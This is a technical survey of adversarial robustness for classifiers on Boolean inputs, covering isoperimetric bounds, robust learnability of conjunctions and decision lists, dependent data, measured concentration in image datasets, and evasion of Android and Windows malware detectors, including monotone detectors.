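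We can also get a sample bound from isoperimetry alone. To keep the adversarial risk below one half with r flips, a classifier's ordinary error must be below e^(−2r²/n). Now suppose a class contains two rules that disagree on a share μ of strings, with μ at least e^(−2r²/n). Then r flips take at least half of all inputs to a disagreement. A sample of m examples misses the disagreements entirely with probability (1 − μ)^m, which is at least one half as long as m is below about 0.69/μ. In that case the learner can only guess between the two rules, and its average adversarial risk over the two targets is at least 1/8. If the class has a pair with μ close to e^(−2r²/n), the learner needs about

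0.69 · e^(2r²/n)

examples or more. Conjunctions always have such a pair, up to a factor of two, because adding one variable to a rule of l variables changes its output on a share 2^(−l−1) of strings.

This is the form of a bound that Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody published in a later paper. Gourdeau and colleagues quote it as 2^Ω(r²/n), where Ω means at least a constant multiple of the expression in brackets, and point out that it gives no useful information until r reaches about √n. With 10,000 bits and 117 flips, this bound requires about ten examples, while the bound for conjunctions requires 10^70. At 1,000 flips, the Diochnos bound requires more than 10^86. It is also more general, since it needs only a pair of rules that are close together and covers many distributions other than the uniform one.

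### Decision lists and the expansion of k-CNF formulas

A k-decision list is a sequence of if-then rules, each with a condition on at most k bits. The first rule whose condition holds determines the output. A spam filter might use the 2-decision list "if the sender is known, accept; otherwise, if there is a link and a password request, reject; otherwise accept". Gourdeau and colleagues proved that for every fixed k, the class of k-decision lists is robustly learnable against log n flips under log-Lipschitz distributions.

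The proof expresses the learned list's mistakes as k-CNF formulas. A k-CNF formula requires several clauses to hold at once, and each clause holds when at least one of its k or fewer statements about single bits is true. Suppose the target uses its fifth rule on some input, the learned list uses its third, and the outputs differ. Then the conditions of these two rules hold and all earlier conditions in both lists fail, which can be written as a k-CNF formula. There is one such formula for each pair of rules with different outputs, and the error region is the set of strings that satisfy at least one of them. The number of pairs is polynomial in n, so it is enough to show that if few strings satisfy a k-CNF formula, then few strings are within log n flips of satisfying it.

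To prove this, pick as many clauses as possible such that no two share a variable.

- If there are many of them, a random string violates a constant share on average. Each flip can repair only one, because they have no variables in common, so log n flips are usually not enough to satisfy the formula.
- If there are few, at most a constant times log n, then every clause of the formula contains one of their variables, since otherwise we could have picked another. We fix these variables in every possible way, which gives polynomially many cases. In each case the clauses that remain have at most k − 1 variables, and the argument starts again with k − 1.

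The process ends with k = 1, where the formula is a conjunction. A conjunction that is rarely true has many variables, so a typical string needs many bit flips to satisfy it.

A learner can then run the ordinary algorithm for decision lists with a much smaller target error, but this requires an extremely large sample. In the published sample size, the exponent on 1/ε is of order 8^k(1 + α)^(2k²), an expression that equals 16,384 for k = 2 and uniform bits. The proof also seems to undercount the cases in the second step, where M clauses can contain kM variables and so allow 2^(kM) assignments. Correcting this makes the exponent larger, but it remains constant for fixed k, so the theorem stands. For monotone lists, whose conditions never require a bit to be 0, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* has a separate argument with an exponent of order k²(1 + α)².

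The k-CNF theorem gives an upper bound on expansion, whereas Harper's theorem gives a lower bound. No useful upper bound can hold for all sets, so the k-CNF theorem relies on the set's structure. Three error regions in the 10,000-bit cube, each with probability 2^(−60), or about 10^(−18), show how large the gap between the two bounds is.

| Error region | Adversarial risk with 13 flips |
|---|---|
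| Hamming ball | about 10^(−17) |
| Subcube with 60 fixed bits | 6 in a million |
| Strings chosen at random | practically 100% |

Harper's theorem shows that the first row is the minimum. The subcube is a 1-CNF formula, and its risk is still small after growing by a factor of several trillion. The random set has no short description, and six flips are enough to reach it from nearly every point.

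### Letting the learner ask questions

So far the learner has only received random examples. Gourdeau and colleagues studied whether it does better if it can also ask about strings near those examples. Engineers often do something similar when they add altered inputs to the training data.

With local membership queries, the learner can ask for the correct label of any string within a chosen distance of a training example. For conjunctions that can require a variable to be either 1 or 0, these queries don't raise the threshold. A learner with at most 2^r examples and 2^(r−1) queries still fails under the uniform distribution, whatever the distance. For any set of 2r variables, 2^(2r) conjunctions use all of them, and any string satisfies exactly one. Each answer of "0" eliminates only that one candidate, so nearly all candidates survive. This argument doesn't cover monotone conjunctions, because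 only one of those uses a given set of variables. Gourdeau and colleagues leave that case open.

Local equivalence queries are stronger. The learner submits a classifier and a training example. The reply either confirms that the classifier is correct on every string within distance λ of the example or gives one on which it is wrong. The learning outcome depends on whether λ matches the adversary's budget.

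Suppose λ is smaller than r and the source produces only the all-zeros string. Let one target output 1 exactly when the first r bits are all 1, and another exactly when the first r + 1 bits are. Both targets output 0 on every string the learner can query, so it cannot tell them apart, however many queries it makes. The adversary can set the first r bits to 1, where the targets disagree, so the learner's risk is 100% for at least one of them.

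If λ = r, conjunctions become learnable for every distribution and every budget. The learner starts with the rule that contains all n variables and their negations and checks it around each training example. Every counterexample is a string that the target accepts and the rule rejects, so the learner can remove at least one requirement. After at most 2n counterexamples, the rule is correct around every training example. With 10,000 bits, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, about 1.1 million examples and about as many queries are enough. The number of examples doesn't depend on r, whereas without queries it grows as a power of 4.

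The same method works for other finite classes, such as halfspaces with integer weights, but it needs more queries. If the absolute values of the weights and the threshold add up to at most W, the learner can use Littlestone's Winnow algorithm with on the order of W² log n queries per example.

Gourdeau and colleagues suggest using an attack to simulate the answers to the learner's queries. They regard this as a form of adversarial training, in which the learner trains on the mistakes that an attack finds. The method requires the true labels of the altered strings. It also requires an attack that never misses a mistake, because the guarantee depends on knowing that no mistake exists when the attack finds none.

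### Is every efficient learner robust to log n flips?

The known thresholds are as follows.

| Class | Distribution | Robustness threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Every non-trivial class | any | 0 |
| Monotone conjunctions | log-Lipschitz | log n |
| k-decision lists, k fixed | log-Lipschitz | log n |
| Parity rules | log-Lipschitz | n |
| Majority rules | uniform | n |
| Halfspaces | log-Lipschitz | at most log n, exact value unknown |

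In every solved case with a log-Lipschitz or uniform distribution, the ordinary learning algorithm withstands log n bit flips when its target error is small enough. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore asked whether every PAC learner that uses polynomially many examples is also an efficient log(n)-robust learner under the uniform distribution. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* still listed the question as open in 2023, and there seems to be no published answer as of late 2026.

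The literal answer to the question is no, and Hamming's error-correcting codes give a counterexample. The Hamming code of length 1,023 contains one in every 1,024 strings of that length, and every such string is within one flip of a member of the code. A string of n = 10,230 bits splits into ten blocks of 1,023. The set T of strings whose ten blocks all belong to the code has probability 2^(−100), but any string can reach T in at most ten flips, which is fewer than log₂ n, about 13.

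A class with just two rules, one that always outputs 0 and one that outputs 1 exactly on T, is easy to PAC learn. The learner picks whichever rule fits the sample, which takes about ln(1/δ)/ε examples. But in a sample of any realistic size every label is 0, and every input is within ten flips of a point where the two rules disagree, so the adversarial risk is at least 50% for one of the targets. With about log₂ n blocks, the probability of T shrinks faster than any power of 1/n, so no polynomial number of examples is enough to avoid this risk.

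The k-CNF theorem doesn't apply to T, because membership depends on parity checks that each involve 512 bits. We still don't know which natural classes behave like decision lists, and halfspaces are the obvious next case. They include both the conjunctions, which limit the threshold to log n, and the majority rules, which are learnable at any budget. A common method for learning without an adversary bounds the error by the average squared difference between the target and an approximation. With an adversary, the bound must average the largest difference in the Hamming ball around each input, and the usual calculation no longer works.

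Several 2025 papers study "robust" or "smoothed" learning of halfspaces, but they solve other problems. Kou and Meka (2025), in *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, allow labels that no halfspace fits perfectly. Finding a nearly optimal halfspace is then computationally hard in general, so they compare the learner with the best that any halfspace achieves when each input bit flips at random with probability σ. They score the learner itself on unflipped inputs. For fixed σ and accuracy, their algorithm runs in polynomial time on a wide range of distributions, without requiring independent bits.

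For halfspaces, too, random flips are a much weaker test than chosen ones. Kou and Meka use a known result that if the bits are independent and we redraw each with probability δ, a halfspace's output changes with probability at most 1.25√δ. For the majority rule on 10,000 uniform bits, redrawing 1% of the bits flips about 50 of them and changes the output about 4.5% of the time. An adversary who chooses which 50 bits to flip can change the output on about 68% of inputs.

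*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran and Klivans, 2025) uses uniform bit strings, but its adversary corrupts part of the training data and leaves later inputs unchanged. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) considers worst-case changes to the input and constructs classifiers whose predictions rarely change under them, but its inputs are continuous and it uses the prediction-change definition. The threshold for halfspaces on the Boolean hypercube therefore remains unknown.

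## Checking the bound when the bits depend on one another

In real data, the bits of a string usually depend on one another. Neighbouring pixels tend to match, and an email with one phrase typical of spam is likely to contain others. Some kinds of dependence only increase the constant in the √n bound, but others make the bound fail.

### Two classes far apart

Suppose a source picks one of two classes with equal probability and then draws 1,000 bits independently, each equal to 1 with probability 0.9 in class 1 and 0.1 in class 0. Strings from class 1 have about 900 ones and strings from class 0 about 100, both with a standard deviation of 9.5. A classifier that outputs 1 for strings with at least 500 ones gets the class wrong with probability below 10^(−221), and an adversary needs about 400 flips to change its output on a typical string.

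An error rate that small would allow high robustness even for independent bits, so a clearer counterexample needs a large error rate. Let the correct label be 1 for strings with at least 500 ones, and let the classifier always output 0. It is wrong on half of all inputs. The other half are about 400 flips from a mistake, so the average distance to a mistake is about 200 flips. If the bits were independent, McDiarmid's inequality would limit this average to 19 flips.

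Each bit on its own is a fair coin, but any two bits agree 82% of the time. The number of ones therefore has a standard deviation of 400, compared with 16 for independent fair bits. Flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a factor of nine, so the source satisfies the log-Lipschitz condition from the learning results, but that condition doesn't restore the √n bound.

Within one class, however, the positions are independent. Suppose the classifier requires 878 ones instead of 500. It then misclassifies about 1% of class 1 and almost none of class 0. A typical string from class 1 is 23 flips from being misclassified, and by Freedman's bound for biased bits, the average distance is at most 30.

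| Flips | 0 | 23 | 46 | 370 | 400 | 430 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risk | 0.5% | 26% | 50% | 50% | 76% | 100% |

The adversary reaches nearly all of class 1 with 46 flips and then gains almost nothing until the budget approaches 400.

More generally, if the overall error rate is 1%, at least one class has an error rate of 1% or more. If the positions are independent within that class and n is large, at least half of the class is within about 1.16√n flips of a mistake. This result is weak when there are very many classes, because the errors may all fall in a rare one. In the extreme case, if every string were its own class, the positions would be trivially independent within each class, but each class would have an error rate of 0 or 100%, and the bound would not apply to the classes without errors.

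### Repeated bits and error-correcting codes

Suppose the source draws a message of m fair bits and writes each bit 2k + 1 times, so n = (2k + 1)m. The classifier takes the majority of each group of copies and then applies some rule to the recovered message. Flipping k bits cannot change its answer, because changing even one message bit takes k + 1 flips.

If the correct label also depends only on the recovered message, we can calculate how much the repetition helps. With 25 copies of 400 bits, n is 10,000 and k is 12. If the classifier errs on 1% of messages, Harper's theorem implies that changing about 23 message bits is enough to cause an error on half of them. Each change takes 13 flips, so the total is about 300, compared with 117 for independent bits. For a fixed number of copies, the distance still grows as √n, but the constant is (k + 1)/√(2k + 1) times larger than for independent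 bits.

Redundancy protects a classifier against flips only if the classifier uses it. A classifier that reads only the first copy of each bit would give the same answers on unaltered inputs as one that uses all the copies, but flipping a single first copy could make it wrong.

Better codes remove the √n limit. The Gilbert–Varshamov bound from coding theory guarantees that 5,000-bit messages can be encoded as 10,000-bit strings so that any two encoded messages differ in at least 1,100 positions. An encoded message with up to 549 flipped bits is still closer to the original than to any other encoded message. If the classifier and the ground truth both decode first, and the classifier errs on 1% of messages, every correctly classified input is at least 550 flips from a mistake. Longer codes of this kind tolerate the same share of flips, about 5.5%, so the distance grows in proportion to n.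 Repetition would need 1,099 copies of each bit to tolerate 549 flips, so 10,000 bits could encode only nine message bits.

These data also have 2^5000 possible inputs, so a large number of them is not enough to make the √n bound hold.

### Weak dependence

If changing one position has little effect on distant ones, a √n bound survives. Kontorovich and Ramanan (2008), in *Concentration inequalities for dependent random variables via the martingale method*, extended the step-by-step proof of McDiarmid's inequality to dependent positions. For each position i and each later position j, they measure how much changing symbol i can alter the distribution of the string from j onwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let D be 1 plus the sum of these effects over all later positions, for the position i where the total is largest. *High Dimensional Time Series Regression Models* (2023) restates their inequality,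 which implies that the average distance to an error region of probability μ is at most

D·√(2n ln(2/μ))

For example, if each bit matches the one before it with probability 0.9, the effect of a change is multiplied by 0.8 at each position, so D is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. With 10,000 bits and 1% error, the bound is about 1,630 flips. This is loose, because an error region of strings with few ones is only about 350 flips from a typical string, but both numbers grow as √n. In the two-class mixture, by contrast, the first bit predicts the class with 90% accuracy, so it affects nearly all later bits. D is about 800, and the bound exceeds the length of the string.

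The doctoral thesis *Concentration inequalities with exchangeable pairs* derives explicit bounds for data without a natural order. The bounds follow from Dobrushin's condition, which limits how strongly each position depends on the others.

### Three questions about the data

To find out whether a √n bound applies to a given classifier, we can ask three questions.

1. Does the error region have any probability under the data? If not, the bound gives no information. The classifier may be safe, or it may be one flip from a mistake on every input, as in the example by Gourdeau and colleagues in which two bits always agree.
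2. Is the error rate within some class large enough to matter? The calculation needs that class's own error rate, and its result covers only that class's share of the inputs.
3. Are the positions independent given the class, or at least weakly dependent? If neither holds, a √n bound needs some other justification.

The third question is the hardest to answer from a sample. A simple first test compares the variance of the number of ones within a class with the sum of the variances of the individual bits, which are equal if the bits are independent. In the two-class mixture, both are 90 within each class, but when the classes are pooled, the variance of the number of ones is about 160,000 and the sum of the bit variances is about 250.

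Bits can pass this test and still be dependent. In a randomly chosen linear code of the size above, any hundred positions are almost certainly independent, so no test of pairs or small groups would detect the dependence. Yet all 10,000 positions together protect the message against 549 flips.

### Measuring concentration in images

Another approach is to search a sample directly for slow-growing sets. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, looked for a region that contains a required share of the images but gains as few as possible when it expands. For ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value, they searched among regions left over after removing a set of boxes. For ℓ2, ordinary Euclidean distance, they searched among unions of balls.

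Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched instead among half-spaces, the sets of points on one side of a hyperplane. Their experiments used only ℓ∞ distance. The table shows the share of test images in the best region found, before and after expansion. MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Data and allowed change | 2019 search | 2021 search |
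|---|---|---|
| MNIST, each pixel by 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, each colour value by 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.49 | 5.14% → 5.83% | not tested |

A classifier that erred only on the region in the second row of the 2021 search would have an adversarial risk of about 6%, so concentration cannot explain why networks do so much worse. In the 2019 comparison, a network trained to resist attacks had an ordinary error of 12.7% on CIFAR-10 and an adversarial risk of 53%, while the search found a region of 14.2% that grew only to 29.2%. On MNIST, the network's adversarial risk was 10.7% and the region grew to 8.3%, so the network looked close to the limit until the half-space search found a region that grew much more slowly.

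Prescott and colleagues also show how correlation slows expansion. For normally distributed coordinates and Euclidean distance, the distance needed to reach a given share of the inputs is proportional to the largest standard deviation in any direction. If 1,000 coordinates have pairwise correlations of 0.64, as the bits in the two-class mixture do, this standard deviation is about 25 times what it would be if the coordinates were independent. Correlation increases the standard deviation of the number of ones in the mixture by the same factor.

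These searches may find regions where no sensible classifier would err. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, prove that for two normally distributed clusters, the slowest-growing region is a half-space at the far end of one cluster, away from the boundary between them. In the two-class bit example, the 1% of strings with the most ones form a similar region. This region is about 820 flips from a typical string in class 0, but its strings are the easiest to recognise as class 1.

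They therefore considered only regions whose images people also find hard to label. Their score compares how many people chose the official label with how many chose the most popular alternative. It averages between 0.17 and 0.23 on the mistakes of leading robust networks, and below 0.1 across all CIFAR-10 test images. They estimated that the highest achievable robustness is about 82% with a minimum score of 0.17, an ordinary error of 8% and ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, compared with 90% without the restriction. The best network reached 66%. The search might miss slower-growing regions, so the true limit under this restriction could be above 82%.

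Zhang and Evans also tested Euclidean distance, but none of the three papers measured Hamming distance, so their percentages don't apply to bit flips. The half-space search is easy to adapt, though, because a bit string reaches a half-space in the fewest flips by flipping the bits that raise its weighted sum most. One can set the threshold so that 1% of a sample lies inside, then count the flips each remaining string needs to get in. If more than half of a large sample is well over 1.17√n flips away, the uniform bound fails for those data. If not, the bound might still fail for some other region that grows more slowly.

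### Localised data and robust classifiers

People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, which seems to conflict with proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, argue that those proofs do not apply to natural images because such images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. They prove that a classifier can resist Euclidean changes of a fixed size only if at least one class has most of its probability in a region whose volume is exponentially small in n. A later paper calls this property localisation, to distinguish it from concentration of measure.

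That paper, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, treats an adversary who may change a limited number of pixels by any amount, which is Hamming distance. Suppose a classifier resists r changes on all but a share δ of inputs, under the corrupted-instance definition. Then some class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a region of volume at most

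C·e^(−r²/n)

where 1/C is the share of the space to which the classifier gives other labels. The proof applies Talagrand's inequality to those other labels. All but a small part of the space lies within r changes of them, and the class must have nearly all its probability in the part that remains.

The same argument works for bits, with the share of the cube in place of volume. In the two-class example, the threshold at 500 still gives the right answer after 300 flips for any string that had at least 800 ones before the flips. By the theorem, such strings can make up at most about 10^(−39) of the cube, and they actually make up less than 10^(−83).

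Localisation alone doesn't make a classifier robust, since two classes might occupy the same small region. It also doesn't prevent concentration. Pal and colleagues give the example of points spread evenly over a cube of side a. The cube's volume shrinks exponentially with n if a is below 1, but the concentration bound for Hamming distance is the same for every a. Each class in the two-class mixture is also both localised and concentrated, so the √n bound applies again once a classifier has a constant error rate within that class.

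A sufficient condition also requires the classes to be separated. Suppose each class k has a region S_k that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class lies within 2r changes of the other classes' regions. The classifier can then output k for every input within r changes of S_k, except where these expanded regions overlap, and its corrupted-instance risk is at most δ + γ. The theorem holds for any distance. For the two-class mixture, the regions can be the strings with at least 850 ones and the strings with at most 150. These regions are 700 flips apart and contain all but about 3 in 10 million inputs, so a classifier can withstand 349 flips on nearly every input.

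Pal and colleagues turned this idea into a classifier, Box-NN, which gives an image the label of the nearest box. A box specifies an allowed range for each pixel, and the distance to it is the number of pixels outside their ranges. Changing one pixel alters each distance by at most 1. If the nearest box with another label is g pixels farther than the nearest box overall, changing fewer than g/2 pixels can't change the label.

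On MNIST, Box-NN guarantees a correct answer after 13 pixel changes for at least half of the test images, compared with 12 for the best earlier method. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it guarantees this for 22 changes, compared with 16 for the one earlier method tested. It does worse than some other methods when very few pixels may change, and Pal and colleagues say that such boxes are hard to learn for more complicated images.

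These experiments give little evidence about localisation, because 13 and 22 are both below 28, the square root of the number of pixels (784). With r = 13, the necessary condition still allows the region to fill at least 81% of the space.

### Dimension or distribution

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved one of the inevitability results that localised data escape. If a classifier assigns a class to at most half of the space, a random input from that class is misclassified or within r pixel changes of another label with probability at least

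1 − 2U·e^(−r²/n)

Here U is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution. For class 1 in the bit example, U is 1.8^1000, or about 10^255. The bound therefore gives no information until r reaches about 767, although 400 flips are typically enough to cross the threshold.

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the data distribution matters more than the dimension. They replaced each pixel of the MNIST digits with a b × b block of identical pixels, an image version of the repetition code. They proved that the Euclidean change needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by exactly a factor of b. The length of the image grows by the same factor, so the extra dimensions make no fundamental difference. Ordinary networks became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but networks trained on adversarial examples tolerated twice the change each time the width doubled, as predicted.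 Networks for CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 input values) were far easier to fool than networks for enlarged digits of about the same size (3,136). Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs.

Enlarged digits are a very artificial case. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) instead uses detailed photographs and AI-generated images, shrunk to several sizes. To measure localisation, the researchers fitted a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most, and wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn). For pictures of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. At these values, the Euclidean version of Shafahi and colleagues' bound is empty. The box around the whole seed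 dataset also had a λ of 2.31 at the larger size, so much of the localisation is common to all classes and is little evidence of how well separated they are.

Even so, attacks became easier at higher resolution. For one network trained to resist attacks on the seed pictures, the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of correctly classified images was 30 times smaller at 400 × 400 pixels than at 64 × 64. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. The design seems the likelier cause. A classifier could first shrink the large image by averaging neighbouring pixels, which can't increase the mean squared change, and then apply the small-image network. If the shrunken image is close to the original small one, this classifier should be about as hard to fool as the small-image network.

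## Applying the bound to malware classifiers

Many Android malware detectors represent an app as a list of yes-or-no features, the kind of input Harper's theorem covers. Researchers often test them on DREBIN, a collection of apps that Daniel Arp and colleagues published in 2014. Each bit records whether an app has a particular feature, such as a permission it requests, a system function it calls or a web address in its code. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, count 545,333 features and 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious. Apps have 48 features on average, and malicious apps have 62. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) gives the same totals and the same average across all apps.

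### From 859 flips to 23

If these bits were fair coins and a classifier erred on 1% of inputs, half of all inputs would be within about 859 bit flips of a mistake. But a fair-coin string of this length has about 272,667 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 369. The number of ones in a typical app is more than 700 standard deviations below that mean, so the 859 figure applies to inputs unlike any real app.

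The figure also depends on how the designer encodes the apps. Web addresses make up more than half of the DREBIN features, and most of them are nearly unique to one app. When Grosse and colleagues removed features that occur in very few apps, their strictest filter left 44,942 features. Many later studies keep only 10,000. A 2025 competition for robust Android detectors used 1,461,078 features of the same types (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, *DeepTrust*, 2025).

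| Feature set | Number of features | Fair-coin flips to reach half of inputs at 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Common later choice | 10,000 | 117 |
| DREBIN without the rarest features | 44,942 | 247 |
| Full DREBIN | 545,333 | 859 |
| 2025 competition | 1,461,078 | 1,406 |

Freedman's bound for rare features avoids this problem because it depends on the average number of ones rather than on n. With 48 features per app and a 1% error rate, the average distance to a mistake is at most about 23 changes. The 500,000 features that the strictest filter removes account for at most six of the 48, so removing them only lowers the bound to about 21.

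The error rate that matters to an attacker with a malicious app is the share of malware that the detector misses. One of Grosse and colleagues' networks classified 98.9% of apps correctly but missed 17% of the malware, which is possible because only 4% of the apps are malicious. With an error rate of 17% and 62 features per app, the bound for the malware class is about 15 changes.

### DREBIN features are not independent

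These bounds assume independent features. If the features were independent, the number of features per app would have a variance of at most 48, and the middle half of all apps would have between about 43 and 53. The real range is 23 to 61. The range for malware alone is also wider than it would be under independence, at 35 to 83 instead of about 57 to 67.

Dependence between features can make the bound badly wrong. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) uses the Hypercube dataset, a newer collection of 224,965 apps from Google Play. The median app has 199 features, and 98% of apps have between 24 and 636. Suppose a classifier errs exactly on the 1% of apps with more than 636 features. Half of all apps would need at least 437 more features to be misclassified, so the average distance to a mistake is at least 218. If features were independent, with an average of 200 per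 app, the upper bound on this average distance would be 45. This classifier is artificial, but a bound for all classifiers must also hold for it.

### How many changes attacks need

Grosse and colleagues let their attack add at most 20 features, all declared in the app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions. Depending on the network, the attack succeeded on 35% to 84% of the malware that the detector had caught, with an average of 10.5 to 17.8 additions. For the network that missed 17% of malware before the attack, it succeeded on 78% of the rest, with an average of 11 additions, compared with the calculated limit of 15.

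The numbers are close, but this is weak evidence that concentration of measure is the cause. The calculation gives an upper limit, so an average of 2 or 5 additions would have been just as consistent with it, and the independence assumption is false. Comparing detectors that use the same features and data is more informative. If concentration determined how many changes an attacker needs, detectors with similar error rates should be about equally robust.

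Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, measured the Hamming distance an attack needed against several networks, all using 10,000 DREBIN-type features. Three of the networks in the table, AT-rFGSM, PAD-SMA and AT-MaxMA, were also trained on altered malware, which is called adversarial training. The last column gives the fair-coin limit for each network's rate of missed malware.

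| Network | Malware missed before the attack | Attacks that succeed with at most 10 changes | Median changes in successful attacks | Fair-coin limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.13% | 95% | 4 | 101 |
| AT-rFGSM | 1.13% | 51% | 10 | 114 |
| PAD-SMA | 0.81% | 36% | 13 | 120 |
| AT-MaxMA | 0.77% | 23% | 30 | 121 |

The lower error rates raise the limit by only about 20%, but the median number of changes rises from 4 to 30. PAD-SMA and AT-MaxMA miss almost the same share of malware, yet evading one takes more than twice as many changes as evading the other. The training method matters much more here than the error rate. These training methods also raise the false alarm rate on harmless apps, from 3.1% for the undefended network to 9.6% for AT-MaxMA and 10.4% for PAD-SMA.

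These counts also depend on the attack. In an earlier evaluation, PAD-SMA kept its accuracy above 83% against 15 attacks with no limit on the number of changes. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's attack succeeded on 95% of the malware under the same condition. An even better attack might find shorter distances for all four networks.

The 2025 competition tested detectors against 25, 50 and 100 feature changes and required them to flag no more than 1% of harmless apps. The winner, DeepTrust, did up to 266% better than the next entrant under these attacks, although both used the same data and feature types. This gap is also hard to explain if the data impose a limit that every detector is close to.

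Herzog and colleagues offer a more direct explanation. The first layer of an ordinary network adds up the learned weights of the features present, so features typical of harmless apps can cancel out the evidence of malware. In one such network, an attack left the malicious features in the app but reduced the share of active units that normally indicate malware from 28% to 13%, and the malicious features no longer determined the result.

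### Bit strings and working programs

An attacker has to produce a working program, not just a string of bits. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the strings a detector sees, from the problem space, which contains the programs themselves. A detector can easily turn a program into a string, but this generally can't be reversed, because many strings correspond to no working program and many different programs can share one string.

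Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on a realistic attack. The attack can use only changes available to the attacker, and it must preserve what the program does. The modified program must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the changes must survive any filtering before classification. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved behaviour by a set of tests.

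Changing a program may also alter features that the attacker didn't intend to change, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. This makes Hamming distance a poor measure of the attacker's effort, because a simple change to the program may flip dozens of bits, and a string four flips away may be impossible to realise as a program. For this reason, they argue that a cap on the number of changed features is less relevant to attacks on real programs.

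Attackers can still evade detectors under these constraints. In tests on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, Pierazzi and colleagues produced working apps that evaded both the original DREBIN detector and a hardened version of it, usually taking minutes per app.

They also affect which definition of an adversarial example fits. A malware author starts with a program that the detector catches and has to keep it malicious, so the error-region, prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions all agree. Grosse and colleagues' success rates fit this case because they count only malware that the detector had caught. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked all the malware in their test set, but the networks in the table missed at most about 2% of it before the attack. Harper's bound also covers mistakes on programs that the flips have made harmless, which are no use to a malware author.

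### When the attacker can only add features

Malware researchers often assume that attackers can add features but not remove them, because the malware may need the ones it already has. In terms of bits, the attacker can turn a 0 into a 1 but not a 1 into a 0.

Allowing only additions, which change zeros to ones, removes the guarantee in Harper's theorem. For example, a classifier on 10,000 fair bits might err on the 1% of strings with the fewest ones, about 4,883 or fewer. If an attacker can flip bits in both directions, 117 flips are enough to reach an error from half of all inputs. With additions alone, a string with more than 4,883 ones can never reach an error, so the risk stays at 1% however many additions are allowed. If the classifier instead errs on the 1% of strings with the most ones, 117 additions are enough to reach an error from half of all inputs.

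Both error regions are Hamming balls of the same size, so Harper's theorem gives the same bound for both. If an attacker can only add features, the largest lower bound on adversarial risk that holds for every error region of probability μ is μ itself.

Reaching a misclassified message is also different from evading detection. The phishing filter misses 1100 and 1101, the phishing messages from known senders. One addition turns the harmless message 1000 into 1100, and the error-region risk with one addition is 37.5%. But the filter flags only 1110 and 1111, and the only possible addition turns the first into the second, so a sender can't get a flagged phishing message through by adding features.

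The filter has this property because it is monotone, which means adding a feature never changes its output from malicious to harmless. The guarantee holds for any number of additions, any number of features and any distribution.

Conversely, a detector must be monotone if adding features to a flagged string can never evade it. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) extend this to other sets of permitted changes in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. They prove that any detector resistant to all the permitted changes can be written as a monotone detector applied to processed features. Their proof builds the processing from the resistant detector's scores, so it doesn't help to find such a detector.

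### What monotone detectors cost in accuracy

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, trained a monotone detector on data from more than a million Windows programs. They kept about 100,000 of 200,000 features, dropping those that an attacker could easily change in either direction. They reversed the coding of some of the remaining features. For example, anyone can remove a trusted company's digital signature from a program, but it is hard to obtain one for malware, so they used 1 to mean that the signature is absent. The easy change then turns a 0 into a 1.

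The monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware with 1.0% false alarms, while an ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% with 0.9%. The difference reflects the omitted features as well as monotonicity. Incer and colleagues also combined a monotone detector with a second detector and flagged a program if either one did. This combination caught 73% of malware with 1.1% false alarms. The monotone part alone caught 56%, and this malware can't evade the combined detector through the changes that Incer and colleagues consider easy.

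Microsoft similarly says that attackers can't evade monotone models by adding clean features and would have to remove malicious ones. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the idea to logs of what a program does when it runs, where each new line can only raise the model's estimated probability of malware.

Monotone detectors need features that attackers can't easily reduce. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without the source code, and none of their attacks evaded a monotone detector that used them. With the larger and more common EMBER feature set, about 27% to 29% of attacks on monotone detectors succeeded. EMBER includes the proportions of different bytes in a file, so an attacker can reduce some features by adding bytes of another kind.

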